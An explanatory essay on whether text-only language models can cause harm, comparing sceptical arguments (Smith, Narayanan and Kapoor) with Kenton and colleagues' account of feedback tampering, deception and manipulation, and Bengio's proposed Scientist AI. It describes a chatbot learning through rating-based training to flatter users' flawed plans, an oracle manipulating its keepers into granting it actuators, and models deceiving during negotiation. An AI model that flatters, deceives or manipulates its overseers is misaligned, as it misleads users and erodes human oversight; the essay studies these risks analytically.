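# Can a System That Only Produces Text Cause Harm? The Limits of Language Models' Agency

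## What a text-only system is, and four versions of the claim that it can do little harm

A large language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text, such as a question, an instruction or half a sentence, and produces words that plausibly come next. Companies have built chatbots, translators and writing aids on this one ability. A *text-only system* is a language model deployed so that its only output is text for a person to read. It has no tools and controls no machines, so it cannot send an email, move money or open a valve. People who work on AI safety disagree about how much this restriction matters. Some regard a system that can only write as close to harmless and would rather focus on systems that act. Others reply that people act on what they read, and that a great many people now read these systems' output.

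### From a prompt to a page of text

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the opening "So long and thanks for". Its example model gives "all" a probability of 44%, "the" 33%, "your" 15% and "that" 8%. The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the response is complete. It answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" is a likely next word, and once the program adds "Charles", "Darwin" is likely to follow.

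Because the program samples, the same prompt can produce different answers, as *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) explains to policymakers. This also matters for estimating harm, because a developer who checks one reply to a dangerous or delicate question learns only what one user might receive. What other users receive depends on chance.

To turn a language model into a chatbot, developers train it further on requests paired with suitable responses (instruction tuning) and place a hidden text, the system prompt, before the user's message to set the system's role and tone. Many recent systems also generate intermediate reasoning steps before the final answer. These steps can make the answer much better, but they are also text and give the system no new way of acting on the world.

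### Chatbots, agents and a term that changed its meaning

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 experts, distinguishes models from systems. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and connections to other applications. "Text-only" therefore describes a deployment, since the same model can run behind a plain chat window in one product and operate a web browser in another. Its access depends on which tools someone has enabled. For example, ChatGPT can open a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a tool for it (*How are AI agents used?*, 2026).

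In *tool use*, a program reads part of a model's output as a command and carries it out. An *agent* is a system that pursues a task over many steps and acts on its surroundings through tools, with little human involvement in each step. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the code that calls the model, runs the tools and loops through reasoning, acting and observing until the task is done.

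There is no settled definition of "agent". *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 deployed agents, required write access to a computer, the ability to choose among tools, and at least three reliable tool calls without step-by-step instructions. Systems that only conversed with users did not qualify. An earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), counted "directness of impact", meaning effects with little or no human mediation, as a sign of agency. Both editions contrast chatbots, which often do harm when a user acts on their output, for instance by deploying malicious code the model wrote, with agents, which can break into a website themselves.

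Some cases are borderline. A chatbot that writes a program for the user to copy is still a text-only system, because the user runs the program. A chatbot that searches the web falls just outside the definition because it has a tool, although that tool only retrieves information. It is still far from what Staufer and colleagues would call an agent.

Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) made the best-known early attempt to mark this boundary in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They distinguished "language agents", whose actions consist only of text output, from "delegate agents", to which people hand over the job of acting in the world. They conceded that the distinction can be fuzzy, because an engineer could connect a language agent's output to an actuator, which is anything that turns a signal into a change in the world, such as a motor, a payment system or a command line.

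The term "language agent" has since come to mean almost the opposite. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (Sumers, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines a language agent as a system that places a language model in a feedback loop with an external environment, and contrasts this with a model that simply takes in text and produces text. Philosophers use the newer sense too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the term to planning systems built around a language model. Anyone who assumes the 2021 meaning will badly misread a recent paper. "Text-only system" avoids that confusion but can cause a smaller one, since some writers, including Barolo (2026) in *From Tokens To Agents*, call a model text-only when it does not handle images or sound. The sense relevant to harm concerns what the system outputs and where that output goes.

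### Four claims that are easy to run together

Kenton and colleagues observed that systems confined to text had received comparatively little attention from safety researchers, perhaps because of a perception that they could do little serious harm. They traced the perception to a 2016 paper on machine-learning accidents by Amodei and colleagues, and they challenged it, partly by describing how such systems might deceive or manipulate. The perception contains at least four separate claims:

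1. Text has no effect on the world except through a reader (mediation).
2. Text adds little to what its readers would have done anyway (small difference).
3. Whatever follows from the text is the responsibility of the reader (reader responsibility).
4. Safety effort therefore belongs elsewhere (priority).

The "therefore" suggests an argument that runs down the list, with each claim supporting the next. It fails at every step.

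A system that can influence the world only through people may still make a large difference. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes such a system as working in a mediated environment, where human intermediaries must interpret its output, decide or act. The paper puts the stand-alone ChatGPT-3.5 of 2022 in this category. But the paper's scale of efficacy, which runs from 0 to 5, depends on how much influence a system has as well as on the kind of environment. A system with intermediate influence through people scores 3, the same as a system with narrow powers over physical things. Comprehensive influence through people scores 4, the same as a Waymo self-driving car. These scores are offered as rough heuristics, and the argument here doesn't depend on their exact values. A general's written orders also affect the battlefield only through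 the people who read them. To conclude that a text-only system makes little difference, one must also show that its readers ignore most of what it tells them, check it, or knew it already. That is an empirical claim, and it could easily be true of film recommendations and false of medical advice.

Showing that a text makes little difference also doesn't show that responsibility lies with the reader, because responsibility depends on what a party knew, intended and owed to others. The size of the difference is at most one consideration among these. Suppose a shopkeeper sells a knife to a man who has just announced whom he means to stab, and the shop next door stocks the same knife. The sale makes almost no difference to what happens, but few people would excuse the shopkeeper for that reason. A reader can also be responsible when a text makes a large difference. A burglar who learned everything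 from one library book, and would have failed without it, is still responsible for the burglary.

Even if readers are responsible for what they do with a text, it doesn't follow that preventing harm from text-only systems is a low priority. A drunk driver is to blame for a crash, but road engineers still put up barriers because they protect the passenger whoever is at fault. If an easy change to a text-only system would prevent an injury, the guilt of the person who misused the text is no reason not to make it. Someone can also accept the priority claim and reject the others. They might think that text does considerable harm but that agents will do far more, so limited effort should go to agents.

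The priority claim depends only loosely on the others, as Kenton and colleagues' position shows. They accept that confinement to text makes a system arguably safer, since it restricts the system's ability to take control of its environment and avoids some physical harms. They conclude that safety researchers should align text-confined systems first, meaning make them behave as people want, because a more restricted system seems easier to control. They add that language systems were improving quickly and that digital products spread faster than physical ones. Their proposed order is now dated, since agents with tools are ordinary commercial products and can no longer be postponed until the simpler problem is solved. But their argument still shows that someone can accept the premise of limited power and use it to argue for more attention to text.

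### What has to happen before text does harm

How well each of the four claims holds up also depends on the kind of harm, so it helps to sort harms by what must happen before anyone suffers. Derczynski, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards*, use terms from safety engineering. A hazard is a potential source of an adverse outcome, a harm is the outcome itself, and a risk combines the likelihood of the harm with its impact. Each of their "risk cards" is a short structured record of one risk, with a field for the actions the harm requires. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Harmful Text*, sort harms by who suffers them: the subject of the text, its reader, its apparent author, or society at large. Combining the two schemes gives three main kinds of harm.

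Some text harms people just by being read. A graphic description of violence can distress a reader without anyone deciding to act on it.

Other text harms the person or group it describes. Rauh and colleagues stress that this can happen even if they have never used the system. Derczynski and colleagues consider such people particularly vulnerable, because they have no part in the process and may not know that the text exists. For example, a false accusation does harm only if somebody reads and believes it, but the person who loses a job over it may never have used a chatbot.

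The largest and most varied kind of harm occurs only when someone acts on the text. Fabricated comments distort a public debate only after somebody posts them as genuine, and malicious code does nothing until somebody runs it. A plausible falsehood that would mislead a patient is acceptable in a novel.

A single output can belong to more than one kind. On the hate speech card, psychological harm to readers and social harm to the targeted group are intrinsic to the text, while the legal risk to a publisher arises only if the publisher prints the text without disavowing it.

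The mediation claim is ambiguous, as this sorting shows. Harm "through a reader" can mean that someone has to read the text or that someone has to choose to act on it. Almost all harm from a text-only system requires a reader, but only some of it requires the reader to choose to act, and reader responsibility applies most naturally to those cases. When reading alone does the damage, the reader may have done nothing except ask a question. When the victim is a third party, a reader who repeats a falsehood may deserve blame, but the victim did not consent to any of it. Derczynski and colleagues write that providers bear responsibility for the models they offer. The remark appears in a list of parties at risk, to explain why a provider's reputation may suffer, and does not settle how providers and readers should share the blame.

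Rauh and colleagues also distinguish *instance* harms, which come from a single output such as a slur, from *distributional* harms, which appear only across many outputs. The sentence "he was a doctor" harms nobody, but a system that makes doctors male more often than any other gender over very many outputs may do harm that no one could find in any one sentence. That pattern doesn't result from any individual reader's choice.

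### Added harm and the baseline

Whether text makes a small difference is a question about quantities. *Added harm* is the harm that occurs with the system minus the harm that would have occurred without it. For one type of harm,

added harm = N × (q₁ − q₀) × S

where N is the number of users, q₁ is the chance of harm per user with the system, q₀ is the chance per user without it, and S is the average severity of a case. The quantity q₀ expresses the *baseline*: what people would have done, read or been told had the system not been available. Likelihood and impact, the two ingredients of risk for Derczynski and colleagues, correspond to q₁ and S. The formula brings in the number of users and subtracts what would have happened anyway.

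Suppose that 100 million people use a text-only system and that 1.2 in a million of them suffer some serious harm, compared with 1.0 in a million had the system not existed. Of the 120 cases among users, 100 would have happened anyway, so the system has added 20, and a newspaper that blamed it for all 120 would be wrong. If the rate with the system were 0.8 in a million instead, the system would have prevented 20 cases.

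Twenty added cases among 100 million people is one for every five million users, which is very hard to detect. Suppose an experiment compared 100 million people who had the system with 100 million who didn't. The expected counts would be 120 and 100, but chance alone would typically move the gap between them by about 15 cases in either direction, so even this impossibly large experiment could miss the effect. A study of a few thousand people could not detect it. For rare harms, finding no difference per person is therefore weak evidence that the total is small. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the number of people using general-purpose AI at almost a billion. Many of them use systems with tools, but at that scale the same rate would mean about 200 added cases.

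The four claims also relate to the formula differently. The mediation claim doesn't determine the value of any term. People usually argue for the small difference claim by considering only q₁ − q₀, but the total depends just as much on N and S. The responsibility claim isn't represented in the formula. Assessing the priority claim requires the total for text-only systems, the same total for agents, and an estimate of how much of each a given amount of effort would remove.

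The formula leaves out third-party victims unless q counts all harm that arises from each person's use, including harm to people who never used the system. Using a single S assumes that cases with and without the system are equally severe on average; if they are not, the bracket must become q₁S₁ − q₀S₀. Distributional harms fit the formula poorly or not at all because they are not tied to any particular user.

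q₀ is the hardest term to settle because it depends on which systems we imagine removing. If one company withdrew its chatbot, most of its users would move to a rival's, and the company could truthfully say that its product adds almost nothing. If every such chatbot disappeared, people would return to search engines, books, friends or professionals, or go without an answer, and the difference might be far larger. The small-difference claim can therefore be true of each of ten competing chatbots but false of all ten together.

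## The case that a system confined to text has little power

Kenton and colleagues traced the perception that text is nearly harmless to two sentences in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016). Amodei and colleagues gave growing autonomy as one reason research on accidents would matter more as machine learning advanced. They wrote that systems that simply output a recommendation to people, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm", whereas machines that control an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

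The argument rests on the difference between recommending an action and carrying it out. If a program recommends opening the wrong valve, an operator can still refuse, whereas a controller opens the valve itself. The claim is modest. It is qualified by "typically" and "relatively", and it concerns only accidents, meaning unintended harm that comes from poor design. It does not cover people who seek harmful advice and intend to use it.

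A system can have a large impact through a narrow channel, so the narrowness of text does little to show that a system confined to it has little power. Amodei and colleagues considered penalising a system's empowerment to keep it from gaining influence. Empowerment is the maximum mutual information between a system's possible actions and its future state, or roughly how many different outcomes, counted in bits, the system can reliably choose among. They noted that it measures precision of control rather than impact. A button that cuts the power to a million houses counts as only one bit, while an agent whose every move somebody writes down has maximum empowerment even if the notes change nothing. Similarly, a chatbot may fill a thousand pages that nobody acts on, or it may answer "yes" to an engineer who asks whether a pump is safe to restart. In the second case, any limit on the harm would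 have to come from the engineer.

### Smith's argument, route by route

Noah Smith, who writes the economics blog Noahpinion, made the case at greater length in *LLMs are not going to destroy the human race* (2023), a few months after ChatGPT appeared. He was writing about extinction, and chatbots that couldn't kill everybody could still ruin some people's lives. But several steps in his argument, if sound, would also apply to smaller harms.

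Smith starts with the mistaken assumption that anything that talks well also has the rest of human intelligence. The assumption is usually right about people, but he compares a language model to the gag in which a fake hand sticks out of a sleeve and everyone assumes there is an arm. The models of early 2023 talked fluently but, he writes, could not do physics or play Go.

Smith also argued that language models do nothing unprompted. The AIs of science fiction think all the time and can therefore decide to act, but a language model computes only when a person tells it to. Someone could leave one running, at considerable expense, but Smith could not see what it would do except produce more text. He considered a scenario partly due to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, in which AI systems steal millions from a bank, pose as researchers to order proteins from a laboratory,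 and pay someone to release the resulting bacterium. Smith replied that language models cannot deal with a banking system or change their internet address unless engineers build and train them specifically to do so.

The remaining ways for a text-only system to cause harm are through people or through machinery that people connect to it. To start a nuclear war, a chatbot would need an officer with launch codes to ask it whether to fire and then take its advice. Smith thought a human was far more likely to launch the missiles unaided, and that any AI with real control of them would almost certainly be a numerical program that didn't use text. He dismissed robots in the same way, since a robot does not act by reading text unless somebody designs it in what he called a very silly way. Engineers were already designing robots like this, as readers of Noahpinion pointed out in the comments with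 examples from Google. Smith was therefore wrong about what engineers would do, but his argument still holds for text-only systems, because a model that steers a robot does more than produce text.

Smith conceded that a chatbot could probably teach terrorists to make weapons. But a chatbot's answers were often wrong, he argued, and wrong instructions would lead the terrorists to waste their resources or blow themselves up. Correct instructions would come from the web, books or papers, where a determined searcher would have found them too, perhaps in twice the time. This argument omits correct instructions that no search would find. The omission mattered little in 2023, but it matters more now that models produce new results. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a critique of the sceptical view, mentions an OpenAI model that disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry. The disproof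 isn't a weapon, but it shows that a model can produce text that nobody could have looked up.

The remaining route to harm is persuasion. Smith granted that a chatbot might in principle talk people into destroying themselves, though he thought this needed more autonomy than the models had. His main answer was that people already do this to one another through cults, charismatic despots and social media trolling. He argued that if persuasion can defeat the safeguards around pathogens or missiles, some zealot will eventually defeat them, with or without language models. He therefore favored making weapons and their chains of command robust to human craziness and error over slowing AI down.

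Smith's argument relies too heavily on the word "eventually". Suppose that ten people a year try to talk the keeper of a dangerous pathogen into releasing it, and that each attempt has one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. With n attempts a year and a chance p for each, the yearly risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, or about 0.1%, and the expected wait is about a thousand years, which leaves enough time to improve the safeguard. If tireless persuaders that cost little to run raised the number of attempts to a thousand a year, the yearly risk would be about 9.5% and the expected wait about ten years. Smith is right that the safeguard eventually fails in both cases, but in the second it fails about a hundred times sooner. His practical advice still holds, because a better safeguard lowers p whoever is doing the persuading.

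### Early failures as a warning

Smith made one more argument, which would apply even to a much more capable model. A chatbot trying to destroy humanity would have to do so with one of its first pieces of terrible advice. If it began by telling people to bet all their money on GameStop shares or to cut off a leg, human organisations would hear about it and be on their guard.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a system has to perform reliably in less critical decisions long before anyone gives it access to consequential ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a system might behave well only until it had power,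 and that leading models had already shown some deception, but they regard this as an engineering problem that developers can work on during testing and deployment.

The argument from early failures is strong for chatbots in one respect, because the same model holds an enormous number of conversations. At ten million conversations a day, a fault that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will occur a hundred times a day. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, "Sydney", which behaved erratically in long conversations. Its developers had evidently not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. The fault emerged in a low-stakes application.

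But a warning requires somebody to recognise bad advice as bad and trace it to the system. That is easy when the advice concerns an amputation, but not when it is slightly worse advice about a pension. Someone who receives excellent instructions for poisoning a person has no reason to complain. Narayanan and Kapoor's own comparison of transport with social media shows the difficulty. When a vehicle fails, attributing the harm to the product is relatively straightforward, whereas research on the harms of social media feeds remains inconclusive and contested. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Private conversation looks much closer to social media.

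Gradual adoption also protects people less from text than from machinery. A hospital can keep a new device away from patients until it has proved reliable, but no institution decides when a chatbot may take part in consequential decisions. A user who asks a chatbot about stopping a medicine has already involved it in one, possibly on the first day.

### Power, and where to put the defences

The normal-technology view is broader than Smith's and covers systems with tools. Its central idea is that intelligence matters less than power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. They accept that AI capabilities will probably rise indefinitely, and they want to stop capability from turning into power. They propose measures including monitoring, fail-safes and the security principle of least privilege, which gives each program only the access its task requires.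 Restricting a system to text applies that principle about as far as possible while keeping the system useful. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes, among other theses, their claim that control can contain the risk without alignment.

A sufficiently persuasive system might get around any such limit by persuading people, so the view also needs a claim about persuasion. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They point out that some earlier persuasion tests measured only whether subjects believed a claim, while others put little at stake, such as a £20 bonus given up to charity. *AI is Not Normal Technology* lists the prediction among those that events have falsified or soon will. Even if the prediction holds, it doesn't cover people who are persuaded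 that a harmful act is in their interest, such as a patient who stops taking a medicine on a chatbot's advice.

The argument about misuse is that a model lacks the context to tell good uses from bad. A phishing email, which lures its recipient to a malicious page, may read just like an ordinary one, and the model has no access to the page. Kapoor and Narayanan applied this argument to biological weapons in an earlier AI Snake Oil essay, *AI safety is not a model property*. They wrote that the information is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining raw materials, culturing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the result. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), they accept that AI may lower some information barriers, but recommend defending the later steps, such as by screening orders for synthetic biology and tracking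 dangerous materials. They also concede that an attacker can skip the slow organisational adoption on which their predictions about the labour market depend. Their case on misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given capability.

This is a better argument than Smith's about the library. It would still hold if a model knew things no library holds, because the reader would still need a laboratory. It is weakest on tacit know-how, the practical skill that experts rarely write down, which Kapoor and Narayanan count among the remaining obstacles. A model that can diagnose a failed procedure supplies some of that skill in words. Smith's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) cites a test of troubleshooting in virology laboratories on which OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% in their own declared areas. Someone using such a model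 would still be some way from a finished weapon, but the score is evidence against treating the model as just a faster search engine.

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think text is harmless either. They name pollution of the information ecosystem among the risks they take most seriously. They exclude overreliance on flawed medical or legal advice from their argument, and say that in such cases it makes sense to study the model itself. They also have little confidence in the safeguard implicit in Amodei and colleagues' remark. They write that when a human must approve every AI decision, either the human tends to become a rubber stamp or the system tends to lose out to a less safe competitor. A text-only system that gives advice relies on this same kind of human approval.

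### What the other side grants

Several readers told Smith in 2023 that he was attacking a straw man. One wrote that basically nobody in AI safety believed the language models of the day would destroy the world, and that the models mattered as a milestone on the way to more powerful systems. Another said they had shown how fast the field was moving, how competition pushed companies to take risks, and how hard it was to control an artificial agent's behaviour. Smith replied that calling language models a step towards more powerful systems assumes that intelligence develops along a single line. He thought they differed in kind from artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical system able to do everything people can.

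The readers were right about what people were worried about, and later events supported them, since developers built today's agents out of language models. But their objection doesn't refute the essay. It is still fair to ask whether a system that only talks can do great damage, even if few people feared the chatbots then on sale.

Kenton and colleagues concede that text-only systems are arguably safer, but they cite a warning from a 2012 paper on "Oracle AI" by Armstrong and colleagues. An oracle in this sense is a machine of at least human intelligence that acts only by answering questions. It runs on a single computer, its operators can reset it, and it has read-only access to background information. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that oracles may be safer than unrestricted AI but remain dangerous. For example, a sufficiently intelligent oracle might manipulate its keepers into giving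 it physical actuators, so the restriction depends on the people who maintain it.

Staufer and colleagues distinguish harm that chatbots cause through their users from harm that agents cause directly. They consider agents that operate a web browser riskier than chatbots that search the web because these agents can run in the background, start in response to events without a new request, and make transactions directly. A text-only system can do none of these things. Smith's observation that a model runs only when asked therefore describes a real safety property, but that property belongs to the chat window and disappears when a developer deploys the same model differently.

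### Which premises still hold

By 2026 Smith was making much the same distinction. He thinks he would still be right if he had written "chatbots" instead of "LLMs". He had missed that computer code is also a language, and an easier one to learn because running a program shows whether it works. His new fears include starvation caused by sabotage of the software in farm machinery, and a terrorist who uses AI to design viruses and break into automated laboratories to make them.

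His correction may still be a little generous to chatbots. A chatbot that writes a program for the user to copy counts as text-only, yet the user may be unable to read the program. Such a user still has to run the program, but does so without judging what it does.

| Premise | What it rests on | Standing in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Output affects the world only through a person | The output channel | Holds for any text-only system, however capable |
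| Physical steps are left to the reader | The output channel | Holds, though the text may make those steps easier |
| The system runs only when someone asks | The way it is deployed | Holds for a plain chat window, fails for many agents |
| Instructions are too unreliable to be dangerous | The weakness of 2023 models | Lapsed as a general safeguard |
| Correct answers only repeat what a search would find | The weakness of 2023 models | Lapsed as a general rule |

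Sceptics often confused limits on a model's output channels with limits on its competence. Rohit Krishnan, whose writing Smith recommended as a better statement of his own ideas, proposed a formula for assessing the threat from AI in Strange Loop Canon's *Artificial General Intelligence and how (much) to worry about it*. It multiplies nine factors, so a value near zero for any one brings the product close to zero. One factor is the ability to act in the world, but Krishnan's complaint was that models got history, geography, physics and causality wrong. Better training can correct those errors without giving a model any tools.

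The premises about the channel amount to little more than the mediation claim. The conclusion that the system has little power also depends on three empirical claims about readers and their surroundings.

One argument that a text-only system has little power is that people check what they read. In *Large Language Models Are Small-Minded*, published in The National Interest, John Arquilla and Peter Denning of the US Naval Postgraduate School recommend using language models for amusement and first drafts but never where an invalid answer could do harm. If users kept to that rule, errors would matter very little, but how far people follow such advice has to be measured. Checking also helps only when the reader wants to avoid the harm, since a bomb-maker who checks a recipe for errors becomes more dangerous.

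Another assumption is that people resist persuasion, at least when they would lose something by giving in. Smith's argument depends on this being true of the few people who guard dangerous things. To be confident that such a system has little everyday influence, we would have to assume the same of ordinary users, who have no training in resisting persuasion.

The third is that the information was already available in a form the reader could have found, understood and used. "Available" can mean that a sentence exists somewhere in a journal, or that this particular reader would have found it before giving up. For Smith's determined searcher, both are true. A less determined person might give up before finding what has been published, so what the chatbot added depends on whether that person would have found the information without it.

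## The case that producing text is a way of acting

People who doubt that text-only systems can cause harm rely on readers to check or refuse bad advice. Kenton and colleagues reply that developers can unintentionally undermine this safeguard, because training may reward a system for getting a particular reaction from people. Such a system still affects the world only through its readers, but training has shaped its text to their responses and weaknesses as well as to the facts.

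### How training can reward an effect on the reader

Kenton and colleagues use *misspecification* for a gap between what designers intended and what they specified. For text, the most important gap concerns rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, each output receives a score, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Conversation has no obvious score like winning in chess, so developers use something they can measure, such as whether a person liked the reply. A reply can then score well without being what the developers wanted.

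Kenton and colleagues cite two experiments in which models trained to produce text behaved in ways their designers hadn't intended. In 2020 Stiennon and colleagues trained a model to write summaries that would score highly with a second model, which had learned to predict human ratings. Eventually the summaries scored highly with the second model but people rated them badly. In 2017 Lewis and colleagues trained a program to negotiate by playing against itself. They rewarded successful deals but didn't penalise unintelligible language, and the program developed a code that was effective in negotiations with its earlier versions but that people couldn't understand. It also learned to deceive, although nobody had designed it to.

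Neither program hurt anyone, and both exploited an automatic score. But if the score comes from people's approval, a system can raise it by doing better work or by changing what people think of the work. Kenton and colleagues call it *feedback tampering* when a system manipulates people into giving more positive feedback. They find this especially worrying in systems that use language, because language is so effective at swaying human judgment.

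### Deception and manipulation without intent

To say when a system deceives, Kenton and colleagues adapted a definition that Searcy and Nowicki had proposed for animal signals. A signal is deceptive when:

1. a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaller, where Y may be the absence of a signal;
2. the receiver responds in a way that (a) benefits the signaller and (b) would be appropriate if Y meant X; and
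3. X is not true.

A harmless fly with the stripes of a wasp meets all three conditions. Birds that see the stripes leave the fly alone, which benefits the fly and would make sense if it could sting. The fly doesn't know what it looks like. Natural selection kept the stripes because of how birds reacted to them, just as training can keep a phrase because of how raters reacted to it.

Kenton and colleagues added the words about an absent signal. Biologists mostly study signals between animals that expect no cooperation, such as rivals, but people expect an assistant to mention a danger. Under clause 2(a), a false statement that earns the system nothing is an error rather than deception. Errors have too many causes for a developer to remove them all, but the developer may be able to prevent false statements that earn reward by changing what is rewarded. Under clause 2(b), a literally true sentence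 can deceive. A chatbot might correctly state that a drug passed every trial its maker published, and leave the reader to conclude that the drug is safe. White lies also count, since the definition doesn't require the receiver to end up worse off.

*Manipulation* usually means persuasion that works by bypassing or impairing a person's reasoning. The definition that Kenton and colleagues propose is wider. A system's communication is manipulative when:

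1. a person registers something from the system; and
2. the person responds in a way that (a) benefits the system and (b) results from at least one of these causes: (i) something has bypassed the person's rational deliberation, (ii) the person has adopted a faulty mental state, or (iii) the person is under pressure, because the system will impose a cost if they don't comply.

A faulty mental state can be a misplaced emotion or desire as well as a false belief. Pressure includes a threat to end a conversation that a lonely user values. Such a threat may leave the user's reasoning intact. The definition needs all three causes because philosophers have tried to build accounts of manipulation on each of them, and none covers every familiar case. An account based on trickery, for example, leaves out peer pressure. As a result, the definition is too broad, and could cover frightening pictures of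 the effects of smoking or a story with a plot twist. Kenton and colleagues accept this because they would rather know about every such case and decide afterwards which are wrong.

Neither definition mentions intent. Nobody knows how to define mathematically what it means for an AI system to try to do something, and asking the system helps only if one already trusts its answers. Developers can, however, inspect the objective they trained it on, so "benefit" can mean a higher reward or a lower error. This works well during training but less well afterwards, because many deployed models receive no further reward. For those models, a response has to count as beneficial if it is the kind that training rewarded. Kenton and colleagues also allow benefit to mean progress towards a goal inferred from the system's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions, but this brings back some of the difficulty they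 avoided by leaving out intent.

### A model that learns to flatter

A developer might train a chatbot on users' star ratings. Users often ask it to judge business plans that have a serious flaw. At first 10% of its replies praise the flawed plan and the rest point out the flaw, so the odds of praise are 1 to 9. Users rate praise more highly, and each round of training doubles those odds. After five rounds they are 32 to 9, so 78% of replies praise the plan, and after ten rounds 99% do. Nobody decided that the chatbot should flatter people, and nothing in the calculation represents a wish to please them.

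The praise still meets the conditions for deception. A user registers it and gives five stars, which raises the system's reward. Five stars would be appropriate if the praise meant that the plan was sound, but it isn't. The praise is also manipulative, because the rating results from a faulty mental state, unwarranted confidence. If the same chatbot praises a good plan, the praise isn't deceptive, even though the same training produced it.

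Suppose the user invests her savings in the plan and loses them. Training selected the praise because it received a high rating, and the loss was a side effect that brought the system no reward. Someone who looked for a desire to ruin users would not find one here, and might wrongly conclude that the training was harmless.

Kenton and colleagues suggest having a separate person evaluate the conversation. Someone with no stake in the plan has less reason to enjoy the praise, but must still notice the flaw. Kenton and colleagues also discuss *debate*, in which two AI systems argue and a human judge picks the winner. Debate assumes that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They favour it on balance, but concede that a simple lie is sometimes more convincing than a complicated truth, so any training that rewards systems for convincing people may also teach them to deceive.

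### Text that has consequences and text selected for them

Any useful text has consequences, but only some text is selected for its effect on readers. A misprint in a tide table could put a boat on the rocks, yet whoever calculates the table works from the moon and the coastline, and would print the same numbers if every skipper ignored them. An advertiser who tries twenty slogans on small audiences and prints the one that sold the most is choosing text by how readers react. The slogan may be true, and like the table, it affects the world only through readers. But it is likely to work even on people who would rather not buy, because slogans that failed with such people did worse in the trial.

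This suggests that the goals behind a text matter more than what the text directly controls. A chatbot trained on ratings can only produce text, but training selected that text for its effect on people. A forecasting program wired to a floodgate can cause physical changes, though its forecasts may depend only on rainfall. Disconnecting the floodgate would protect the valley from a wrong forecast, but restricting the chatbot to text does not prevent the flattery.

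Selecting text for its consequences isn't always bad. A teacher does it when she rewrites an explanation until the class understands. It matters which effect she wants and whether her pupils would endorse it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model that has only learned to continue human text isn't goal-directed, but that instruction tuning and training on human feedback typically give it goals. Even an untuned model can serve a goal if someone writes the goal into the prompt and has the model continue the text as a person with that goal would.

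### A system that only answers questions

Bengio and colleagues propose a system that would explain and predict without pursuing anything, which they call *Scientist AI*. Its world model generates causal theories that could account for the available data. Its inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y and returns the probability of Y given X, taking all the plausible theories into account. This makes it similar to the oracle that Armstrong and colleagues discussed in 2012. (How to confine an oracle, and whether it could talk its way out, is the subject of a separate literature.)

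Bengio and colleagues expect Scientist AI to be safer because they think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, affordances (the ability to act on the world) and goal-directedness. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, has no affordances, however intelligent they are. Bengio and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control of a system. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but has very limited affordances and is meant to have no goals. An ordinary chatbot confined to text also has limited affordances, but confining it to text does not remove its goals.

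Several features of the design are supposed to prevent the system from developing goals. The system learns from a fixed body of data, so nothing that happens in the world can raise its score. It keeps no memory between questions, so it cannot carry a plan from one to the next. Given the data and some prior assumptions, each question has a single correct probability, which leaves no room to choose an answer for its effects. The method also favours short theories, and a hidden agenda would make a theory longer. Ten extra bits of description divide a theory's prior probability by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. More computing power should bring the answers closer to the correct probabilities, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to make the system safer. They contrast this with current systems, which experiments suggest become more prone to deception when trained with more computing power. Scientist AI should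 give the flawed business plan the same low probability of success whether or not the user wants to hear it.

They concede that its answers would still influence the world, because people would use them to make decisions. One could even regard an oracle as an agent that acts indirectly. If developers rewarded it for long-run accuracy, it might learn to make the world more predictable. And if there were several predictions that would each come true if announced, even a system that only predicts might in effect be free to choose among them. Their main solution is to ask counterfactual questions, such as how likely an event would be if nobody ever saw the system's answer. A second copy of the system could also estimate whether releasing an answer would do harm, for instance by influencing an election, so operators could withhold it.

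Bengio and colleagues also concede that people could misuse a truthful machine. It could help someone design a biological weapon or work out which propaganda would best suppress an opposition party. Someone could also turn it into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with a certain goal would do, carrying out the answer and reporting the result. The researchers propose that the system screen such questions and answers for danger, but they stress that technical measures will not be enough without laws and international treaties.

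### Is an adviser an agent if people follow its plans?

People follow advice even when they have asked for it only once. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the online forum thread that announced the paper proposing Scientist AI, one participant wrote that the system would be an agent if anyone carried out the experiments it suggested or acted on its advice in any way. Another answered that agency depends on how developers train a system, not on what users do with its output.

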